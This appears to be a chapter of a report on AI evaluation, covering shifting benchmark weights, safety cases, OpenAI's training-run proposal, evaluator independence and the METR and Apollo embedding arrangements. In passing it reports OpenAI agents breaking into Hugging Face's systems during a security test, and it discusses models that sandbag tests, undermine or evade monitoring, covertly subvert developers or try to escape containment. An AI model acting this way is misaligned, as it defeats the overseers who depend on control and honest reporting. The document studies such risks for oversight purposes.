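| 4.1.1 | Starting point | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2 | Science exam dropped, tests of office work and long documents added | 55 | 57 |
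| 4.3 | Harder programming tasks, test of workflow automation added | 53 | 53 |

Astra lost eight points and Fable lost 13 within about a week because Artificial Analysis changed what went into its total score, not because the models had got worse. If a benchmark with a tenth of the weight is replaced, and a model scores 95 on the old one and 40 on the new one, its total falls by 5.5 points.

Artificial Analysis (2026) had good reasons for the changes. It dropped the science exam, GPQA Diamond, because the best models were already close to the maximum score, which left little room to distinguish them. It also wanted more private test sets, which developers can't train on. According to TRT Haber, the share of private tests rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3. But the same changes erased Fable's five-point lead. Someone who thinks scientific knowledge matters more than automating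 office work could reasonably prefer the older index, and neither version shows which model is more intelligent regardless of how the tests are weighted.

Buyers would also learn more from the separate results for Fable and Astra than from their tied total of 53. TRT Haber reports that Fable did better on knowledge work and scientific computing, while Astra did better on programming in a terminal and on workflow automation. Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. A software company would probably choose Astra, and a research institute might well pay more for Fable.

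Comparisons over time need the same care as the comparison between ARC Prize's two harnesses, because only scores from the same version of the index can show how much a model has improved. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gave the score of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, as 65. That is 12 points above Fable 5.1's score of 53, but one point below the 66 that Fable 5.1 scored on version 4.1.1.

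Above all, the index ranks models without grading them. A score of 53 doesn't show that a model is good enough to answer benefit claimants' questions or safe enough to release. No threshold on the index could show this, because high marks for programming can offset low marks for anything else.

### Safety cases

People deciding whether a system is safe enough often use an argument instead of a score. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain, for example, required offshore oil operators to produce them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

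A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and attaches evidence to each. The agency's main claim might be that its chatbot discloses a medical record to the wrong person in no more than one in a million conversations. It could support this with three further claims:

- The chatbot fetches the wrong record in no more than 100 conversations per million.
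- Every reply passes through the filter.
- The filter misses no more than 1% of wrong records.

The agency's logs and its tests with planted records already support the first and third claims, and a map of the system would support the second. If all three are true, the main claim follows. The agency still needs a standard under which one in a million is acceptable, just as AI companies need thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

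A weighted score can hide a failure that would defeat a safety case. Suppose engineers discover that a new email feature bypasses the filter. The evaluator might give the records system 10, the filter's accuracy 10 and its coverage 4, for a reassuring average of 8. In the safety case, the second claim is now false and the main claim no longer follows, however accurate the filter is, because each necessary claim is a minimum requirement.

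A safety case can allow one safeguard to make up for another, but only if it includes an argument that the safeguard does so. If two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when the safeguards fail independently, but at least 5% do when 5% of attacks use a trick that defeats both. The average of the two safeguards' scores is the same in both situations, whereas a safety case has to include a claim about whether they fail together.

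Such arguments matter most for AI when tests can't settle the question. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model. Its developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform on tests, or undermine the monitoring. They would then have to argue from something other than low test scores, such as containment that would hold even if the model tried to escape.

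#### OpenAI's proposal

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security test. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of *reinforcement learning*, the training stage in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

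The documents would cover three kinds of safeguard: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring what it does. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would, for example, check that their training tasks don't reward cheating, limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. An alert could pause a run automatically.

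The proposal also includes rules for challenging the safety case, as the Chinese business journalist 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company carries out a plan for pausing all affected runs. A weighted score has no equivalent of this last rule, so if a new flaw lowered the score by two points, nobody would know whether that was enough to stop.

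The guidelines cover only training, so a sound case under them wouldn't show that the finished model was safe to release. By November, OpenAI had extended the idea. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company now relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it knows less about how the model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment after release.

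#### Arguments written to reach a conclusion

The main criticism of safety cases is that their authors set out to show that the system is safe. People who look for evidence of safety tend to find it, and to stop looking once they have enough. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety case authors should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

The standard warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The safety case ran to several hundred pages, which persuaded people that somebody had already asked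 the necessary questions. A slightly lower safety score might at least have prompted them to ask.

OpenAI's dissent addresses this danger by giving someone the job of proving the safety case wrong. It will help only if dissenters sometimes succeed. If no dissent has changed a plan after 20 training runs, either the safety cases are remarkably good or the dissents have become a formality too. Publishing how many runs the dissents stopped or altered would help outsiders tell which.

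A dissenter may also fail to think of a danger that the authors missed. Thezvi considers OpenAI's guidelines a great improvement on current practice but worries about their reliance on listing risks, and doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The worry is reasonable, because a safety case supports its main claim only if its list of ways to fail is complete, and a more capable system can fail in ways its developers haven't imagined. In the agency's case, the list left out claimants who phone and impersonate someone else. A weighted score also leaves out unimagined risks, but the omission is more harmful in a safety case because readers come away believing that someone has shown the total risk to be acceptable.

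## Choosing the evaluator: independence, access and publication

OpenAI's proposal for training runs calls for someone from another team to attack each safety case, but that person still works for OpenAI. Buyers, regulators and the public usually want an outsider's judgement as well. Calling the outsider "independent" doesn't tell them much, because an evaluator can be independent of the company in some respects but not others.

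### The parts of independence

Suppose the supplier of the benefits agency's chatbot hires a testing firm, which reports that the chatbot meets the agency's standard. Before relying on the report, the agency should ask five questions.

1. Who paid? A firm that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be gentle, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result.

2. Who selected the evaluator? A supplier that knows which firms are strict can hire a lenient one. The lenient firm may sincerely believe in its methods, so nobody has to be corrupt for this to bias the result.

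3. Who set the questions? The firm may have done careful work on the wrong subject, for example by testing the chatbot only in fluent English because that was what the contract covered.

4. Who controlled access? If the firm saw only the finished chatbot, it can't tell whether the developers trained it on the test questions.

5. Who controlled publication? The supplier may have had the right to edit the report, or to put it in a drawer.

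A supplier that controls publication can mislead readers even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose the chatbot's true accuracy is 73% and the agency's standard is 75%. In a test with 500 independent questions, the chatbot has about a 17% chance of reaching 75% by luck. If the supplier hires five firms and each writes its own 500 questions, the chance that at least one of them reports a pass is about 60%. The supplier can then publish that report and withhold the others.

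An evaluator can refuse payment from a company and still need its approval to publish. METR, the research organisation that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, is unusually independent on payment. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for assessing companies' models, although companies have given it access and free use of the models. But METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post reporting the results. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers still can't know what the post would have contained if approval hadn't been required.

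### What happens when developers pay

In *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (2020), Rebecca Wolf and colleagues looked for a sponsorship effect in about 170 studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, an American government service that checks research on educational programmes against standards for study design. The average gain was about 0.3 standard deviations in studies that a programme's developer had run or commissioned, and less than 0.2 in independent studies. An average pupil would move up about 12 percentile points with the first gain and fewer than eight with the second.

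The Clearinghouse had already screened the studies, so poor design is not the obvious explanation for the larger effects. Wolf and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that developers who pay for evaluations have better programmes. Developers could instead be leaving disappointing studies unpublished, or choosing tests that match what their programme teaches. They may also help the schools in their studies to use the programme properly, in which case part of the larger effect is real but most schools that buy the programme won't get it.

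Drug trials show a similar pattern. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed comparisons of industry-sponsored and other studies, and found that the sponsored ones reported favourable results about 27% more often. The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks of method, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A sponsor can influence a result without breaking any rule of good design, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival's. A reader who checks only a study's method will therefore miss some of the sponsor's influence.

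Both findings come from comparing studies that differ in other ways too. The best evidence that the evaluator's incentives cause the difference comes from an experiment on factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it, and the auditor sent the report to the state's pollution regulator. Some plants paid less than a proper audit would have cost.

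Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They used a lottery to put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee high enough to cover the work. Soon after the audits, engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

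Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were inventing numbers to show compliance. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

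The same audit firms often worked under both systems, so the new rules didn't succeed by selecting more honest auditors. This is a reason for caution when someone cites an evaluator's good reputation to vouch for it.

The experiment has two limits that matter for AI. First, it introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. An AI regulator that copied only central payment might see much less improvement. Second, Gujarat's auditors measured the gas in a chimney, and another engineer could repeat the measurement a week later. No instrument shows whether a model would deceive its developers, so a false or careless answer to that question is much harder to catch.

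### The insider's knowledge and the outsider's freedom

Evaluators usually give up some freedom in exchange for access. METR labels its assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as done without company involvement. Anyone can download these models, so METR could test them without asking permission and publish what it liked. But it couldn't look at the training data or ask the engineers what had gone wrong during development.

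Without such knowledge, an evaluator may be unable to reach a verdict. In 2023, METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a later Alignment Forum post, quotes ARC's warning that nobody could reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities until ARC had tested the final version and done some further training of its own. METR described these early exercises as informal pilots.

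An evaluator who sees only the finished model also starts too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that testing the finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety organisation, gives an example of what such an evaluator cannot check. If a model does well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down because the developer trained it to do well on that test, the result is weak evidence about other situations. Only someone with the training data can find out whether this happened.

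Insiders give up some independence to get this knowledge. They sign confidentiality agreements, need the company's goodwill to get back in the next year, and socialise with the people they are judging. Scriven's warning that an evaluator may come to identify with a project applies to anyone who works beside its staff for months. An outsider who doesn't depend on the company can be blunter, but is more likely to be wrong about how it works.

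Embedded and outside evaluators are worth having together, since each can notice what the other is badly placed to see. If an embedded team reports that a company's monitoring works well, but outsiders keep finding undisclosed misbehaviour, somebody should ask the embedded team to explain the discrepancy.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed his company to having embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The arrangements the two companies then made differ a good deal.

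#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

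METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

The exception for architecture has a plausible reason. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share architectural details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. The risk of leaks is also why METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, which keeps METR's other experts from checking the team's reasoning.

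CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator access. METR is in the third, which gives the most access. Evaluators in the second tier get less access but may also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier and needs the company's approval to publish. A reader who hears that "independent evaluators" reviewed an Anthropic model should find out which tier they were in.

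Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and admits that the comparison isn't perfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, raises another in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, while this scheme has six people, who will receive as many documents as an employee does. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. Krell sells security services and has seen only the announcement, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute. METR's reports will be more useful if they list what the team didn't have time to examine.

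#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It promised them some of the internal resources that its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of these resources that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible.

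Apollo has published the most detailed terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who writes as thezvi, quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- Training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming don't provoke subversion.
- The models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
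- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

These are good questions, and specific enough that Apollo could get a negative answer. But OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo examine only certain models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

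METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests and, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*, check whether models are ready for release in 2027. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

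| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors; staff may talk freely, with three exceptions | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Agreed models, periods and data; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
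| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run, then a test of monitoring | Saved versions of the model and records of its behaviour | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

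Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is formative evaluation and shouldn't count as an outside verdict on them. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire refused. Turning down that much money counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but the possibility of a future purchase still complicates its role as an assessor of OpenAI.

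METR takes no fee from either company. OpenAI has said it offers to pay outside assessors, some decline, and payment never depends on the results. That rule removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but the hope of another contract may still influence an assessor. Readers of a report by Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire should check whether it states who paid for the work and how much of the organisation's income comes from AI companies.

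#### What Apollo may repeat

Apollo's most unusual term is that it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down a training run. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's statement. Readers won't know whether the statement concerned a trivial detail or the most important thing Apollo learned in four months.

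There is a case for the rule, since employees can be mistaken or hold grudges, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour. But Apollo could address this problem by asking for OpenAI's response and printing it next to the claim, as journalists do. The present rule gives OpenAI control over evidence that often matters most when records are incomplete.

#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

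In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the November terms fall well short of this. She said that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

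OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September.

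The critics are right that OpenAI's terms don't meet Altman's pledge. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages could do little of their job. OpenAI's reply amounts to a defence of starting small, which is reasonable but isn't what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics, but is still glad that credible assessors are doing valuable work that no law required OpenAI to allow.

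The new terms are also much better than what came before. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that two METR employees and a third researcher spent six days on site when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. That is at most 18 working days between them, compared with roughly 500 for Apollo's team. The three researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a person's.

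The approved list matters more than the missing Slack account, in my reading of the incentives at least as they appear from outside.

 

An employee who has noticed something alarming may not want the company to know that she reported it, but under OpenAI's terms she can't speak to Apollo without OpenAI finding out. Anthropic's staff may talk to METR unless the subject falls under an exception. METR has asked developers to go further and allow private interviews.

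#### The dismissals

The question of who may talk to evaluators became more pressing when OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The two sides give different accounts. According to RBC-Ukraine, the dismissals were over confidential information that researchers had passed to METR's auditors. The three said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was backing away from its promise to embed evaluators. Korbak wrote in November that such auditing works only if auditors really get the same access as employees, and he called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

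Both accounts could be true. Any employer may dismiss someone who gives secrets to outsiders, but whether these employees did so improperly depends on what the evaluators were entitled to know. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle that without seeing the terms of the investigation and a list of what the employees disclosed. Whoever was right, an engineer who has watched a colleague lose his job after dealing with evaluators will probably say less to the next ones, unless she has written rules on what she may share.

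#### Reports since October

METR has published several relevant reports this autumn, but they are poor evidence about embedding. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. That work preceded the November agreements. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, as it had done with earlier reports before its staff moved in. In a post quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the work behind METR's November report on Anthropic's pace of development was separate from the embedded arrangement.

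These reports show that outsiders can find faults in a few weeks when a company lets them try. Readers should learn more about OpenAI's terms from Apollo's two reports, because they will be able to count how often OpenAI declined to confirm what its employees had said.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Pooled funding and random assignment

With pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund and someone else pays the evaluators from it, as in Gujarat. An annual levy of $12 million would be a tiny expense for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. It would raise $72 million a year, a large sum for evaluators and about as much as METR raised in donor commitments in the six months to August 2026.

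Deciding who runs the fund is difficult. If the contributors appoint its board, they will still influence who gets the money. If a government appoints it, evaluators may hesitate to criticise a model that the government uses. Donations avoid both problems, but donors who give because they fear AI may prefer alarming results to unremarkable ones.

Random assignment stops a company from choosing a lenient evaluator and removes the evaluator's incentive to please the company so that it is chosen again. It works best when many evaluators can do the same job. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but very few organisations can assess a frontier model for deception, and assigning a biosecurity team to do it would waste time. Each new evaluator would also need security checks and weeks to learn the company's systems. A lottery among the qualified organisations in each speciality would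 reduce the waste, but with only two or three to choose from, the result would be easy to predict.

Repeat checks may be easier to copy than the lottery. If an evaluator has slanted ten findings and a second team re-examines a random 20% of all the findings, the team has about an 89% chance of examining at least one of the ten. The team still has to recognise the slant, which is easier in a test score than in a judgement about a model's intentions.

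#### Accreditation and compulsory audits

Under accreditation, an authority decides who is fit to evaluate. Two California bills take this approach. One of them, SB 813, would in its 2025 form have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained some protection against lawsuits. Developers could choose only a licensed evaluator, and the licensed bodies would decide what to evaluate, because they would write the standards. But if developers choose among several bodies and pay the one they choose, the bodies have a reason to compete by being lenient, and the legal protection gives developers more reason to seek a lenient one.

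AB 1405, also in its 2025 form, is more modest. It would have AI auditors enrol with the state, which would publish a register and accept complaints about misconduct. A company could then avoid auditors with a bad record, but it could still pick any auditor on the list. Both bills could also keep out small or new evaluators who can't afford the paperwork, in a field that already has too few.

Illinois' SB 315 concerns independent audits of large AI developers. Requiring an audit prevents a company from having no evaluator. But Gujarat had compulsory audits before the experiment, and they were mostly worthless, so a legislature that requires audits should also decide who picks and pays the auditor. New York City's law on hiring algorithms leaves that choice to employers, who hire their own auditors, and some then decline to publish.

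The White House accord is voluntary. It commits its signatories to independent assessments of their safety controls, which addresses part of the third question by specifying what is assessed. OpenAI's November agreements show how much discretion the accord leaves companies over the rest, since OpenAI chose the assessors, negotiated a different scope with each and decided which employees they could meet.

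#### Standards and published terms

Evaluators can also refuse bad terms together. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has written a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations, including conditions that affect payment and publication. Companies still choose their evaluators, so a company that dislikes the conditions can hire one that hasn't adopted them. The standard will therefore constrain companies only if buyers and regulators ask whether an evaluation met it.

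The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse. How much any clearinghouse would help depends on its powers. If it collected fees and matched evaluators with companies, it would address payment and selection, but would also create a powerful new intermediary. A clearinghouse that only collected reports would address publication. It would do most good if companies had to register each evaluation before it began, because a supplier that hired five firms to test its chatbot could then no longer hide four failing results.

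Publishing the terms of an engagement costs almost nothing and doesn't require a law. An evaluator can state at the front of a report who paid, who chose the evaluator, who set the questions, what the company withheld and what it removed from the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to METR's conclusions. Apollo got OpenAI's permission to describe the conditions and limits of its work.

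Publishing the terms helps readers decide how much weight to give each finding, though it doesn't change the terms, and a company may accept the embarrassment to keep control. If Apollo reports a problem that it found in OpenAI's training data, the terms give no reason to doubt it. But readers should be more cautious about a report of no complaints from employees, because OpenAI chose which employees took part.

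## Checking the quality of an evaluation

An evaluator who takes no money from the company and has full access can still ask the wrong question, misread the data or deliver the report too late, after the contract has been signed. Someone therefore has to check the evaluation itself, and professional evaluators have written standards for this.

### The thirty standards

The best-known standards are in *Program Evaluation Standards*, by the Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation (JCSEE), a coalition of professional associations founded in 1975. The third edition, from 2010, divides 30 standards into five groups. More than 400 people took part in the reviews, trials and hearings that led to it.

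| Group | Purpose | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The people concerned find the evaluation useful | Evaluator credibility; attention to stakeholders; negotiated purposes; explicit values; relevant information; meaningful processes and products; timely and appropriate reporting; concern for consequences and influence |
| Feasibility | The work is practical and efficient | Project management; practical procedures; contextual viability; resource use |
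| Propriety | The evaluation is legal, fair and right | Responsive and inclusive orientation; formal agreements; human rights and respect; clarity and fairness; transparency and disclosure; conflicts of interests; fiscal responsibility |
| Accuracy | The findings and judgements are dependable | Justified conclusions and decisions; valid information; reliable information; explicit programme and context descriptions; information management; sound designs and analyses; explicit evaluation reasoning; communication and reporting |
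| Accountability | Other people can check the evaluation | Evaluation documentation; internal metaevaluation; external metaevaluation |

Among the utility standards, timely reporting matters most to an agency with a deadline. If the benefits agency renews its chatbot contract in March, a report delivered in May is too late to inform the renewal, however good it is. Under the explicit values standard, evaluators should state their value premises, for example that a wrongful refusal of benefits is worse than an overpayment of the same size.

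Feasibility depends partly on not asking too much of people. Call-centre staff who have to complete a 40-minute form after every call will fill it in badly or not at all, so the procedure isn't practical. Under the resource use standard, spending $200,000 to evaluate a $150,000 pilot is hard to justify unless the result will guide a much larger programme.

Two propriety standards apply before the evaluator collects any data. The first is a formal agreement, which should state each party's obligations and who may publish. The second is respect for human rights, which requires a plan to protect the claimants whose conversations the evaluator will read.

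The accuracy standard on explicit reasoning requires evaluators to document every step from the data to the verdict. If a report goes straight from "80% of the answers were correct" to "the chatbot is ready", the evaluator has left out the level of accuracy that the agency needs. The documentation standard, in the accountability group, covers both what the evaluators planned and what they did, so a reader can check whether they dropped an outcome halfway through.

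JCSEE warns that these one-sentence statements don't convey the full standards, which take up a whole book. The statements are so broad that people could all agree to use a "technically adequate" design and still disagree about whether 500 test questions are enough.

#### Federal standards and the association's roadmap

American federal agencies have had a shorter set of standards since 2020: relevance and utility, rigour, independence and objectivity, transparency, and ethics. These overlap heavily with the Joint Committee's standards but are stricter about independence. The Joint Committee asks evaluators to identify and address conflicts of interest. Under the federal standards, agencies should also protect the selection and work of evaluators from political and other undue influence, which an evaluator can't do alone.

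The two sets of standards also differ on changing an evaluation after it has begun. The Joint Committee wants evaluators to keep negotiating the purposes with the people concerned. Under the federal standards, agencies should document the purpose, the methods and the plan for releasing the findings beforehand, partly so that nobody can tailor the study to produce a particular result. Suppose that six months into the chatbot trial, a claimants' charity asks the evaluators to measure debt as well. The evaluators can satisfy both sets by adding debt, labelling it as a late addition and keeping the original main outcome. The federal standards have no separate requirement to evaluate the evaluation itself.

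The American Evaluation Association (AEA) belongs to the coalition and supports its work but has not formally adopted the standards, according to AEA's *The Program Evaluation Standards*. AEA wrote its own *Evaluation Roadmap for a More Effective Government*, updated in May 2026, for the government. Since the first edition in 2009, AEA has urged federal agencies to evaluate programmes throughout their lives, protect evaluators' independence and publish the results. The roadmap is therefore more useful for explaining why an agency keeps producing bad reports than for judging a single report.

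### When standards conflict

An evaluator often can't meet every standard at once, and may have to give up precision to finish on time. Suppose the agency must decide about its chatbot in four weeks, which gives the evaluators time to write and mark only 150 independent questions. If the chatbot gets 80% right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 73.6% to 86.4%, so the evaluators can't be confident that it meets the agency's pass mark of 75%. With three months and 1,500 questions, the same result would have a margin of 2 points, and the chatbot would clearly pass.

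The better choice depends on whether the agency can reverse its decision. If it can extend the contract for three months, it should use the quick result despite its wide interval and also ask for the longer test. If it has to sign for five years, it should try to postpone signing.

Confidentiality conflicts with documentation in a similar way. Other researchers could check the evaluators' marking if they had the full transcripts, but the transcripts include claimants' descriptions of their illnesses. Removing names may not be enough, since a rare disease and a small town can identify someone. The evaluators could instead let a second team read the transcripts under the same confidentiality rules, and publish that team's opinion. Readers still couldn't check the marking themselves, but they would no longer have to rely on one team's judgment.

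The Joint Committee doesn't rank its standards, so when two standards conflict, evaluators have to decide which takes priority. They should record that decision, because readers may otherwise be unable to tell a deliberate compromise from carelessness.

### Metaevaluation

*Metaevaluation* is the evaluation of an evaluation. Scriven coined the word in 1969. The Joint Committee asks evaluators to examine their own work, and asks clients and others to encourage outsiders to examine it too.

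A metaevaluation can be formative, done while the evaluation can still be changed, or summative, done after it is finished. If an outsider reads the plan for the chatbot trial and notices that all the test questions are in fluent English, the evaluators can still rewrite them. Once the trial is over, the outsider can only warn readers about the fault. An important evaluation should have both kinds of check.

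A metaevaluator needs more than the final report, because the report alone doesn't show whether the evaluators did the work badly or just described it badly. The contract shows who controlled publication, and comparing the original plan with the report shows which outcomes the evaluators dropped. With the data, someone can repeat the main analysis. Interviews with staff and claimants can show whether the evaluators misunderstood what they saw.

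Many people have rated evaluations with a checklist that the evaluation theorist Daniel Stufflebeam based on the Joint Committee's second edition. The long version has ten checkpoints for each standard. An evaluation that meets nine or ten is rated excellent on that standard, and one that meets two or fewer is rated poor. The metaevaluator can then combine the ratings, but under Stufflebeam's rules an evaluation fails overall if it is poor on any of four standards, including valid information and justified conclusions. This seems right, because delivering a report on time and keeping good financial records can't make up for a false conclusion.

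#### What metaevaluators have found

In 2013, Molly Hageboeck and colleagues reviewed 340 evaluations of foreign-aid projects for USAID, then the main American aid agency. They scored the reports, which dated from 2009 to 2012, on 37 features, such as whether the evaluators described their methods and limitations. Over that period, 25 of the 37 features became more common. Reports also tended to score better when the team included an evaluation specialist, although USAID may have assigned specialists to the projects that were easiest to evaluate.

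The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined a sample of 173 foreign-aid evaluations from 2015. It estimated that 73% met all its quality criteria at least partially. Even by this generous standard, more than a quarter failed at least one criterion entirely. In about 90%, the questions fitted the programme's goals, so relevance was not the main weakness.

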